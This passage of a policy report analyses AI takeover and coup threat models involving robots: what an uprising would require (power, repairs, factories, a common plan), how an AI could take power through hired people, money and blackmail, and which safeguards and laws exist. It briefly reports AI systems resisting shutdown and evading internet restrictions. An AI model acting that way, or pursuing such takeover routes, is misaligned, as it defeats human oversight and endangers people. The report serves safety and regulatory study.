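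Understanding the purpose of an instruction makes a robot easier to control, but only if the robot gives that purpose more weight than its task. A kitchen robot that understood why people order a halt would put down a hot pan safely before stopping, and a patrol robot wouldn't treat its off button as an obstacle to its patrol. Such a robot might also question an order that its real owner would never give, whereas a robot without that understanding would obey anyone who has the password. But if a robot had a different aim from its operators, understanding them well would make it better at deceiving them.

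Wiener argued that a slave cannot be both perfectly obedient and perfectly intelligent: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Robot owners rarely need complete obedience or complete intelligence. They can choose a model that understands instructions well and limit what it learns about how it is supervised. For example, a robot that moves pallets has to predict where a forklift driver will turn, but it doesn't need to know when its supervisor is away.

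## What robots would need to overpower people on a large scale

In Čapek's play, the robots win but then can't make more robots, because one of the humans has burned the instructions. Real robots would run into this kind of trouble much sooner. To overpower many people and stay in power, an AI model that had formed its own goals and could predict its operators would still need bodies, electricity, spare parts and factories. In 2026, people supply nearly all of these.

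### Numbers

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the industry's association, the International Federation of Robotics (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). That is about one robot for every 1,600 people. Most of these robots are arms bolted to the floor, so a person can escape one by stepping back a few metres.

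Fewer robots move around than stay in one place. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025 (IFR, 2026), and nearly half of them carry goods.

Humanoids are rarer still. The market research firm Counterpoint counted 16,000 new ones in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*) and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026 (Eastmoney, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). That makes about 54,000, or one for every 150,000 people. Other firms' counts differ a lot. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists totals of 19,100, over 22,000 and over 30,000, and the largest covers only Chinese makers. Even so, the world total is probably below 100,000. More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in that half-year were for entertainment, research and recording training data, and only 13% were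 for manufacturing (Counterpoint Research, 2026).

*Physical AI*, a Georgetown University primer (VerWey, 2026), points out that the IFR doesn't count drones or self-driving cars as robots. Armed drones would matter far more in a fight than welding arms, so the IFR's figure of 5 million is a poor measure of military strength. But drones also depend on people to build them, charge them and load their weapons.

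### Bodies and batteries

VerWey wrote in February 2026 that humanoids could finish half marathons and dance, but struggled to find their way down a street and couldn't do work that needs dexterity. Walking has improved quickly, and in December an AI-powered humanoid made its way along a crowded Fifth Avenue. Dexterity is harder to improve. VerWey adds that industrial robots that handle boxes and car parts well fail badly with soft, stretchy things such as cloth, and that robots generally do best at the one job they were designed for. To overpower people, robots would have to do unfamiliar jobs in places where people had locked the doors and blocked the stairs with furniture.

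Industrial arms usually have no battery, so cutting the power to the building stops them. A humanoid typically carries a battery of 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed average draw of 1 kilowatt, it runs for two to four hours. Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes on a charge.

The total amount of electricity wouldn't be much of an obstacle, since a million humanoids drawing 1 kilowatt each would use about as much as one large nuclear reactor produces. But people run the power stations and the grid, and they could switch off the lines that feed the chargers, though this would also cause a blackout for people in the same area. The robots would then have to take over those lines within hours.

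### Repair, parts and factories

Walking machines wear out. If 100,000 humanoids worked round the clock and each averaged 1,000 hours between breakdowns, about 100 would fail in the first hour. Without repairs, half would be out of action after 29 days. The 1,000-hour figure is invented, but even at 10,000 hours, half would be out of action in less than a year.

People do these repairs today. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, had built 20,000 of them by September 2026. It told Global Times that supply chains and long-term maintenance are entirely separate challenges from building a working prototype (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

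Even robot makers have trouble with spare parts. Each company designs its robots differently, so a knee joint from one make is unlikely to fit another. VerWey cites analysts who found that a few parts are still hard to mass-produce, including touch sensors and planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push. Robots that seized a warehouse of parts could keep operating only until the scarcest part ran out.

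Robots would need factories to make new parts, and factories still rely heavily on people. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or about one for every 66 employees (IFR, 2026). Singapore, which ranks second in the world, has 873, or about one for every 11. These ratios somewhat overstate the human share of the work, because one robot can do the work of several people. Tesla and Figure AI plan production lines on which robots help build robots, according to Counterpoint Research. Even if those lines ran without staff, people would still mine the metal, make the chips and drive the trucks.

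### Communication and a common plan

Robots in one fleet can already receive orders together, but robots from different makers usually have no shared command system. People also run the phone networks and data centres that many robots depend on, and could shut down those services. A shutdown might not stop robots that run the same AI model on their own computers, because they could act alike without exchanging messages.

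Of these requirements, a common plan looks furthest from being met. No AI model is known to direct robots across several makers, and the experiments on shutdown resistance found single systems trying to finish a task rather than many systems pursuing a shared aim. But this could change faster than anything else on the list. AgiBot and Unitree shipped about three-quarters of all humanoids in the first half of 2026, so updates from these two companies could reach most of the new ones within days, whereas a new factory takes a year or more. While the physical shortages last, they are therefore a more dependable barrier than the lack of a plan.

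### The industrial explosion

The shortages would end if robots could do all the work that goes into making robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, sets out how this might happen in three stages.

At first, AI systems direct human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, and the AI would tell each of them how to do the job better. Forethought guesses that physical output could rise about tenfold. Better workers would account for a factor of two, better-run firms for a factor of three, and office workers moving into manual jobs for another factor of two.

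Robots would then take over the physical work, including making robots. Factories in a network would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The network as a whole could reproduce everything in it, without any single robot needing to copy itself.

The final stage is nanotechnology, in which machines too small to see build things from tiny pieces. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and Forethought expects the same of machines. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought estimates that the fastest doubling time robots might reach is days or weeks. This is the most speculative part of the note. Such speeds are physically possible, since fruit flies reach them, but nobody knows how to build a machine that can do what a fly does and also make cars.

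The middle stage matters most for an uprising. Forethought reports that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Using two methods, it estimates that the next doublings would take about a year each once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

One estimate starts from how fast factories can produce more factories. In 2022, American manufacturers added value worth about half of all their buildings and machinery. If they had made only new buildings and machinery, they would have doubled their stock in about two years. This calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, but Forethought expects the gains from running factories around the clock to outweigh it. Forethought also assumes that AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

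The other is to calculate how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its price in five months. Forethought raises this to between one and two years, because a growing robot population needs new factories and can't rent space in old ones. It then roughly halves that estimate, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

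The table starts from the IFR's 5 million industrial robots and keeps each doubling time constant.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | The 9% growth in 2025 | 7.7 million | 12 million |
| 6 years | The latest doubling, by Forethought's count | 8.9 million | 16 million |
| 3 years | A more cautious estimate | 16 million | 50 million |
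| 1 year | Forethought's main estimate | 160 million | 5.1 billion |

Forethought expects the number of robots to grow faster as they become cheaper to make. It thinks the number would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. There would then be more than 2.5 billion robots after just over five years.

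This growth can't start yet, because it depends on AI-controlled robots that can do every physical job in the chain. Forethought is also less sure of the one-year doubling time than its main text suggests. Its appendix concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years", so the table includes a row for three years. With a three-year doubling time, there would be one robot for every 160 people after ten years, compared with more than one for every two people with a one-year doubling time.

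VerWey gives reasons to prefer the slower figure, though not in reply to Forethought. Batteries, motors and sensors improve far more slowly than software, and low profits discourage new companies from making parts. VerWey also puts the price of a humanoid at $50,000 to $500,000. At the top of that range, the robot in Forethought's example would take 25 months to pay for itself instead of five, without allowing for new factories.

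Construction time is a harder limit. A new factory usually takes one to two years to build. Forethought acknowledges that doubling the robot population in five months would require building factories in weeks, which might not be possible with today's technology.

Raw materials look less restrictive, at least in bulk. Five billion humanoids of 70 kilograms each would weigh 350 million tonnes, about a fifth as much as the steel the world makes in a year. Forethought expects energy to run short before materials do. But one slow supplier can limit production. If chip factories could double their output only every six years, the number of robots that needed those chips couldn't keep doubling every year. Forethought acknowledges that such a bottleneck could slow growth.

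Fast growth is common for popular products. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. Shipments of humanoids nearly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that shipments will almost double each year, to more than 510,000 in 2030. That would still be fewer than the 600,000 industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. People also do most of the building, so the growth stops if they stop. The share of the work that people still do is therefore a better warning sign than the number of robots. If robots were built without people, two or three years seems a more reasonable guess than one for each of the first doublings.

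### Taking power without robots

In the first stage Forethought describes, AI systems run much of the physical economy and people do the physical work. An AI system that worked against its operators could use people in the same way. It could steal or earn money, rent computers, hire contractors who never learn who is paying them, and blackmail or persuade officials. A hired electrician can already do almost everything that is difficult for a humanoid robot. The OpenAI research model that got around its internet restrictions in September 2026 did so without a robot body.

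Perfect control of every robot would therefore not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. People also have to control which accounts, funds and computers an AI system can use, whether or not it operates a robot.

An AI system that relied on people would be vulnerable, however, because they could refuse, talk to the police or change their minds, and the more people it needed, the more likely that would be. It also couldn't get rid of people afterwards, because its data centres would shut down once nobody maintained the power supply. Robots would remove its dependence on people. Forethought notes that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, which is a good reason to watch robot production even if the takeover would begin on computers.

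### Coups with obedient robots

The danger may also come from people who command obedient robots. In Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that robot soldiers would remove the need for human soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Alt and colleagues add that in a sufficiently automated army, a coup could need the agreement of only a few people at the top instead of thousands.

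A small group is also better at keeping a secret. If each person in a plot has a 1% chance of warning someone, a plot of 5 people has a 95% chance of staying secret, and a plot of 500 has less than a 1% chance. Real plotters influence one another, so the chances aren't independent, but the difference is so large that the small group would still have the advantage.

Robots would need to do much less to carry out a coup for human plotters than to stage an uprising of their own. The plotters could pay technicians to charge and repair them. The robots would have to hold a parliament, a broadcaster and a few barracks for some days, while an uprising would require them to run an economy for years. They also wouldn't need to form a common plan, since they would get their orders through the army's command system. No army can yet replace its infantry with robots, but this could happen long before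 robots can build and maintain themselves, so the danger of a coup deserves attention first.

### What follows, and what it would cost

The barriers to an uprising exist mostly because robot technology is still immature. As robots improve, people will have to choose to keep some of these barriers, and keeping each one will mean giving something up.

**Keeping people in production and repair.** A simple safeguard would require a person to install a secret key in each new robot before its motors will run. At one hour per robot, 1,000 inspectors working 1,800 hours a year could activate 1.8 million robots, three times the number factories installed in 2025. Paying each inspector $40,000 a year would add about $22 to the price of a robot. The cost would become serious only if production grew very fast, which is when the check would be most useful. Inspectors would also need grounds to refuse,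 such as a missing order or an unknown buyer, or they would approve everything.

Repair needs a similar rule. Alt and colleagues warn that robots with access to their own hardware could remove their safeguards. Only people should therefore work on safety controllers, even if robots change each other's batteries and wheels. A robot in a remote mine might then stand idle for a day or two until a technician arrived.

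Governments could limit how far robots make other robots by licensing factories that run without people and capping their output. This would slow growth, which would otherwise bring cheaper housing, food and care as well as more robots. A country could also fall behind its rivals. If it limited its robots to doubling every two years while a rival's doubled every year, and both started with 5 million, it would have 28 million after five years and the rival 160 million. Few governments would accept such a limit unless their rivals did too, particularly if robots also decided wars. A limit without China would achieve little, since China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025 and Chinese makers supplied around 85% of humanoids, according to Fortune (2026). Large factories are hard to hide, which would make a shared limit on them easier to check than one on software.

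No single person should be able to direct a large share of a country's armed robots. Different commanders could control different units, and orders to act inside the country could also require approval from a court or parliament. Getting approval takes time that an army may not have. A drone 5 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres per second, arrives in 100 seconds, too soon for three people in different cities to confer. One commander could therefore be allowed to shoot down drones approaching a base, while any order to move robots into a city would need several approvals. International rules might eventually require command to be divided this way, but governments are still negotiating over autonomous weapons.

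**Keeping essential services able to run without robots.** A remote halt is of little use if it would starve a city, because an official who learned of a dangerous fault in the robots that deliver the city's food might well leave them running. According to Alt and colleagues, once machines do most of the work in a warehouse or port, owners redesign the place around them, and the staff who knew how to do the work by hand leave. They compare this to cities built for cars, which planners have spent decades trying to change back.

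Food distribution, hospitals, water and power would each need enough trained people and ordinary equipment to provide a basic service without robots. If robots could replace 100 workers at a port, keeping 10 of those workers to practise with manually driven vehicles would use up a tenth of the savings in wages, and the owner would also have to pay for the vehicles. Ten people couldn't unload everything, so the port would also need a list of which cargo to unload first. The owner could test this by switching the robots off for one day each year and counting the containers of food and medicine the staff moved.

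## What laws and standards require today

Most of the detailed rules for using robots are in technical standards. Committees of engineers write these standards, and companies often have no legal duty to follow them. Laws are broader, and many apply to robots only because a robot is a machine, a product or a piece of work equipment.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO, which publishes the main international robot standards, is a private organisation and can't fine anyone. Its standards gain force when lawmakers, customers and insurers rely on them.

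European law leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The law might require reliable controls, for example, and a standard would specify how often a circuit may fail. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, the standard counts as harmonised, and authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use another method but has to show that the machine complies with the law. For some types of machine, following a harmonised standard also lets the manufacturer assess its own product instead of going to an outside body, according to the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026).

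A customer can make a standard binding through a contract. A supermarket chain that orders 50 robots can refuse delivery unless they come with a certificate, and a manufacturer that loses enough orders this way will probably get one. An insurer can charge more for an uncertified robot or decline to cover it. Germany's accident insurers also publish safety guidance, including the guide to performance levels by Hauke and colleagues. After an accident, a court may treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

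None of this helps if no standard fits the robot, which is still a common problem with humanoids.

### Standards for industrial and service robots

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks that arise because a robot moves around | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Industrial and medical uses | 2014 edition, with a revision in final draft in mid-2026 |
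| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that have to balance | Homes, public places, military and medical uses | Committee draft in mid-2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Medical and military uses, and robots that ISO 10218 or 13482 covers | Working draft |

The requirements are clearest for installing robot arms in factories. ISO 10218 requires the maker and the installer to assess the risks, and it covers the force limits, safe distances and protected settings described earlier. The United States has adopted it as a national standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025.

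Existing standards fit a humanoid in the same factory less well. BSI, the British standards body, points out that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, while the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would make the standard ready in mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a planned European version, which the EU could later cite as a harmonised standard.

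ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* will not cover many humanoids, even when it is finished. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It doesn't cover robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, which would exclude a humanoid that a person steers remotely at all times. It also leaves out the hazards of working in freezers and of carrying dangerous loads such as acid or molten metal. A second part, on how to integrate these robots into a workplace, is still to come.

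Humanoids that work among the public come under ISO 13482 instead. In mid-2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* listed a revision of the standard as awaiting formal approval. The revision sets safety requirements based on the conditions under which people and robots touch. The testing company Intertek advertises a webinar on the updated "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, which suggests the new edition is out or nearly out.

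A performance standard can't replace any of these. In September 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported the publication of the first international standard for legged robots, which sets out tests of how well they cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot could do well in these tests and still be dangerous to people near it.

### The European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. Before selling a robot, the manufacturer must assess its risks, meet a list of essential safety requirements and document how it did so. The robot then carries the CE mark.

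Some of these requirements deal directly with autonomous machines. The safety controls must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by outsiders. A machine whose behaviour evolves must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If an autonomous mobile machine has a remote supervisor, the supervisor must be able to stop it or move it to a safe position. A manufacturer could meet much of this with a separate safety controller and a well-designed fleet halt.

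An outside body must assess any safety function that relies on "self-evolving" machine learning. This might include the camera system that detects people for Digit 5, since it uses AI. But it is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers models that stop learning before they leave the factory, the kind a cautious manufacturer would choose.

The other main European law is the AI Act. Its Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for signs of trouble, override its output and halt it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, their own tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

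In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Article 14 therefore no longer binds a robot maker merely because the robot is a machine with high-risk AI in it. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

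The change is meant to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) had called the combined requirements "confusing and tangled". But EUROGIP warns that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, a robot maker has to follow the Machinery Regulation's rules on supervision, which are less detailed than Article 14 about what the supervisor has to understand.

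The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for other AI systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. One reason for the delay was that the supporting standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

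Few robots may count as high-risk even in 2028. Under the two conditions in the British memorandum, the AI must either have a safety purpose or be able to endanger people if it fails, and the machine must belong to a category for which the law normally requires outside assessment. The department expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present.

An AI model that plans a humanoid's tasks probably meets the first condition, because someone could be poisoned if it confused bleach with lemonade. But it may not meet the second, because planning chores is not a safety function of the kind that triggers an outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer could argue that only the system that detects people is high-risk, although that system would have no part in choosing the bottle. The Commission could settle the question when it writes the new requirements.

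The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for people injured by robots to claim compensation. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective robot can claim against the company that supplied its AI model as well as the company that built its body, without proving that either was careless. The victim still generally has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, although a court can presume this when the technology makes it too difficult to prove.

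### China

China has moved fastest on rules written specifically for humanoids. Its first six national standards for them take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Five cover the robot itself, from perception and planning to movement and handling objects, and the sixth covers simulated tests. They include these figures:

| What the robot does | Figure in the standards |
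|---|---|
| Walks near people | At most 0.5 metres per second, as a recommendation |
| Walks on flat ground with no load | Able to reach at least 1 metre per second |
| Measures its own posture and joint positions | At least 200 times a second |
| Grips rigid objects with one arm | Succeeds at least 90% of the time |
| Grips soft or fragile objects | Succeeds at least 85% of the time |
| Extracts and combines information for planning | At least 95% accurate |

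Most of these figures measure competence rather than safety. E Lei, who led standards work at the Beijing centre that drafted the movement section, said they are minimum requirements. A robot that drops 15% of the fragile things it picks up would pass, which may be acceptable for eggs but not for a glass of hot tea. The planning figure is more unusual, because the drafters found no comparable standard abroad. But it measures whether the robot's information is correct, and a robot can correctly identify a child and a kettle and still pour at the wrong moment.

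Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan, published in August, to create at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028. These would include common rules for giving each robot a unique identity.

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethics. The other eight cover matters such as electrical and mechanical safety, encryption and data recording (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). The ethics standard would require a robot to make clear that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on. Users would have to agree before any intimate contact, and could turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch. Xinhua reports that the ministry is seeking comments from 3 to 9 December on its plan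 to write the standards, not on finished texts.

Each robot would also carry a tamper-proof code, so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible. The code would help operators keep the inventory needed for a fleet recall and make stolen robots harder to resell. It would identify the machine but not the person who gave it an order, so investigators would also need signed commands and reliable logs.

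China's science ministry issued separate ethics guidelines for robot research and development on 30 November. Under them, people should be able to take manual control of a robot to suspend, adjust or end what it is doing, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). The aim is similar to that of Article 14, but these are only guidelines, and they concern how developers design robots more than how owners use them.

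### The United States

American law has few rules written for robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, relies mainly on rules for all machinery. For example, technicians generally have to shut off a machine's power and lock it off before they repair it. Employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. No law requires employers to follow a voluntary standard such as ISO 10218, but OSHA can use one to help show that a hazard was recognised.

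These duties fall on the employer, not the robot's manufacturer, whose main legal risk is a lawsuit. Under most states' product liability law, an injured person can claim compensation for defects in the robot's design or manufacture, or for missing warnings. Following a standard helps the manufacturer's defence but doesn't guarantee a win. The law is less clear about a company that supplies only an AI model, because courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product. Someone injured by a robot's bad decision may therefore have a stronger claim against the company that made the robot arm than against the one that trained the model.

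Bills aimed at robots have tended to address particular fears. A 2023 Massachusetts bill, supported by the robot maker Boston Dynamics, would have banned making, selling or using robots with weapons mounted on them, with exceptions for the military. It didn't pass in that session. Ted Lieu's bill on shutting down AI models, mentioned earlier, targets the companies that develop them. It could work for a robot whose planner runs in a data centre, but would be much less effective for one that carries its own copy.

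### Armed robots

Safety rules for civilian robots mostly don't cover military use. The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which is meant to cover industrial and service robots in one standard, also excludes defence.

In the United States, the main document is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 edition requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment by choosing where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, although many people think it does.

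The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing. Weapons should end an engagement or request further instructions if they can't complete it within the commander's limits. Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the Pentagon can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. It can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. These powers make the directive a weak safeguard against misuse by the people at the top, which is the main danger in a coup with obedient robots.

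No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to them, so an army may not use them to attack civilians deliberately. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draw up a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments haven't decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. As of December 2026, the talks have created no new international obligations for armies buying armed robots.

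### A humanoid moves from a warehouse to a care home

Suppose a German warehouse uses a humanoid robot to carry containers. In spring 2027 it sells the robot to a care home, which wants it to carry laundry and bring residents their meals. Many of the rules that apply to the robot change, even though its body and software stay the same.

| | In the warehouse | In the care home |
|---|---|---|
| People nearby | Mostly trained adult staff | Frail residents, visitors and staff |
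| Relevant ISO safety standard | ISO 10218 in part, and later ISO 25785-1 | ISO 13482, unless the use is medical |
| Workplace safety law | Protects the staff | Protects the staff but not the residents |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Doesn't apply directly | Applies directly only to emotion recognition that is new or significantly changed from December 2027 |
| Required accuracy of the AI model's decisions | None | None |

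If a robot moves from a warehouse to a care home, its safety controls may no longer be reliable enough. Performance level d may be enough in the warehouse, where a worker can usually step aside, but a resident with a walking frame often can't, which points to the stricter level e. The care home can't reach level e by changing a setting, because the level depends on the circuits inside the robot.

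The force limits may also be wrong for a care home. The limits for contact with industrial robots are based partly on tests of when healthy adults began to feel pain. A push that a warehouse worker would barely notice could knock over a 90-year-old, who might break a hip. Prather adds that existing standards neglect emotional influence and untrained users, and a care home has to deal with both. For example, a lonely resident might follow the robot down a staircase.

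The rules are less clear about who has to notice all this. The manufacturer assessed the robot for its intended use and for misuse it could reasonably foresee. Under the Machinery Regulation, someone who modifies a machine in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and adds serious risk by doing so, takes on the manufacturer's duties. But the care home hasn't modified the robot. It has to check that the robot is suitable for its staff to work with, and it owes its residents a general duty of care, but neither duty requires a new certificate. The simplest protection would be for the manufacturer to state clearly in the manual that the robot isn't suitable for care homes, and for buyers to read the manual before choosing a robot.

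A new function can bring in other laws. If the robot checks residents' pulses for medical purposes, it may become a medical device, which needs separate approval and falls outside ISO 13482. If it infers from their faces whether they are sad, the AI Act counts this as emotion recognition, a high-risk use, though detecting pain doesn't count. Article 14 covers emotion recognition systems from 2 December 2027, whatever the rules for machinery. But under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, a system is generally exempt if the same type was on sale or in use before that date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Emotion recognition that the care home's robot already had in summer 2027 would therefore stay exempt until such a change. The Act already bans employers from using AI to read their staff's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so the robot would have to exclude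 nurses' faces from its emotion recognition.

In China, the planned ethics standard would matter much more in the care home than in the warehouse, because it is aimed at robots that work closely with people. In the United States, care home staff would have the same OSHA protection as warehouse staff, but residents would rely mostly on nursing-home regulations, which require homes that receive federal funding to keep accident hazards as low as possible.

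None of these rules limits how often the robot's AI model may make a dangerous decision. Suppose a resident asks for her tablets and the robot brings her neighbour's, walking at 0.5 metres per second, touching nobody, and holding out a cup that looks right. The manufacturer should have considered this error in its risk assessment, and the family could sue afterwards. But a regulator checking in advance whether the robot chose tablets well enough would have no required test or pass mark to use.

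Stop circuits have such a pass mark. If the same limit applied to the planner, and the planner made 30 decisions an hour that could injure someone (an assumed figure), level d would allow fewer than one dangerous mistake in 30 million decisions. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 90 million decisions with no dangerous mistakes. A thousand robots working round the clock would need four months to make that many, and the manufacturer would have to start again each time it changed the model. The best published guardrail tests on real robot arms cover a few hundred trials at most.

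This explains why standards committees have kept to speeds, forces and circuits, which engineers can measure. Perlo and colleagues find that current regulations are poorly suited to highly autonomous robots, and that robots that keep learning undermine the usual way of testing, since the robot in use may no longer behave like the one tested. Sárosi also found that safety standards lag behind the technology. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by counting digital changes as modifications, but only if the manufacturer hasn't planned them. A company that announces regular updates from the start could therefore arguably replace the whole planner overnight without a new assessment.

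The rules also cover some kinds of control failure better than others. Most address error, and newer ones, such as the Machinery Regulation's security requirements, address misuse by outsiders. Only general protections, such as emergency stops that work whatever the AI does, apply to opposition by the AI itself. No standard or law described here requires manufacturers to test whether a robot's AI model tries to avoid being switched off, although Palisade Research has already run such a test on a robot dog.

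## What an oversight framework for more capable robots would need

A regulator could fill the gaps in current law by setting a pass mark for an AI model's decisions and requiring tests for shutdown resistance. A large buyer could act sooner by refusing robots that don't meet its own conditions. Either would have to decide which robots need extra checks, how much evidence to demand, what to keep checking after the robots start work, and who pays for injuries.

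Suppose a hospital group wants to buy 2,000 humanoid robots to carry meals, laundry and medicines. They would run the same software as 8,000 others the manufacturer has sold elsewhere.

### Sorting robots by what they could do

It is safer to sort robots by what they could do than by the manufacturer's stated use, because an owner can change the use without changing the machine, as when the care home bought the warehouse humanoid. The thresholds in this table are examples, and a regulator would have to adjust them with experience.

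| Feature | Extra checks apply if | What the checks would require |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and speed | The robot exceeds the Class I limits in ISO 10218 | Independent tests of its stop and movement limits |
| Range of tasks | It accepts open-ended instructions | Independent tests of its decisions, and a guardrail separate from its AI model |
| Access to the public | It works around children, patients or untrained adults | Lower force limits and a more reliable stop |
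| Ability to repair or alter robots | It can open another robot or install software on it | No access to safety controllers, and a person's inspection after each repair |
| Number under one command | One account or update can reach more than 1,000 robots | Halt drills, staged updates and two-person approval of fleet-wide orders |

A robot would have to pass the checks in every row that applies to it. Every row except the one on repair applies to the hospital humanoids, while only the first applies to a welding arm behind a fence. A robot vacuum is weak and has one job, but the last row applies to it because its manufacturer may be able to update a million of them overnight.

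Sorting robots by capability makes some harmless ones expensive, because a humanoid that only dances on a stage needs the same stop tests as one that works in a hospital. A manufacturer could avoid the requirements for a capability by building the robot without it, for example by fitting weaker motors. A software limit shouldn't count, because the next update could remove it.

Perlo and colleagues also want stricter requirements for riskier robots, since a children's toy and a driverless limousine need different tests. They propose that national bodies certify AI-driven robots before public use. Each robot would have a model card describing its training data, test results, safety measures and intended settings, and the law could restrict it to those settings. The hospital robot's card might list wards and corridors but not operating theatres.

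Robey and colleagues focus on the robot's own safeguards, so their advice on rules, checkpoints and training data would help a certifier decide what to inspect. The Physical AI Safety Institute, which its founders are still setting up, plans 12-week fellowships to train researchers on real robots and workshops to develop safety tests. Certification would need such people, because Perlo and colleagues think laboratories that now check materials and locks can't realistically be expected to judge AI-driven robots.

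Certifiers would also need to be independent. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every AI model in one study approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The researchers called for independent certification like that in aviation or medicine. A private laboratory that depends on manufacturers for income has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should choose which laboratory tests which robot.

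None of this settles how well a robot must perform to pass. Perlo and colleagues mention the strict option of allowing only robots that have been quantitatively proved safe. Such proof is realistic for a force limit but much less so for decisions, because nobody can write down every rule a robot would have to follow. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, give one such rule as an example, which is not to hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. A regulator therefore has to rely mostly on tests to judge a robot's decisions.

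### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot fails to stop with probability p each time someone orders it to. The chance that it stops n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. If a robot stops in all n trials, people can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

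To show that stops fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, the manufacturer needs 30,000 trials without a failure. If it plans to allow one failure, it needs about 47,000 trials. The table shows what different test results would mean for the manufacturer's fleet of 10,000 robots.

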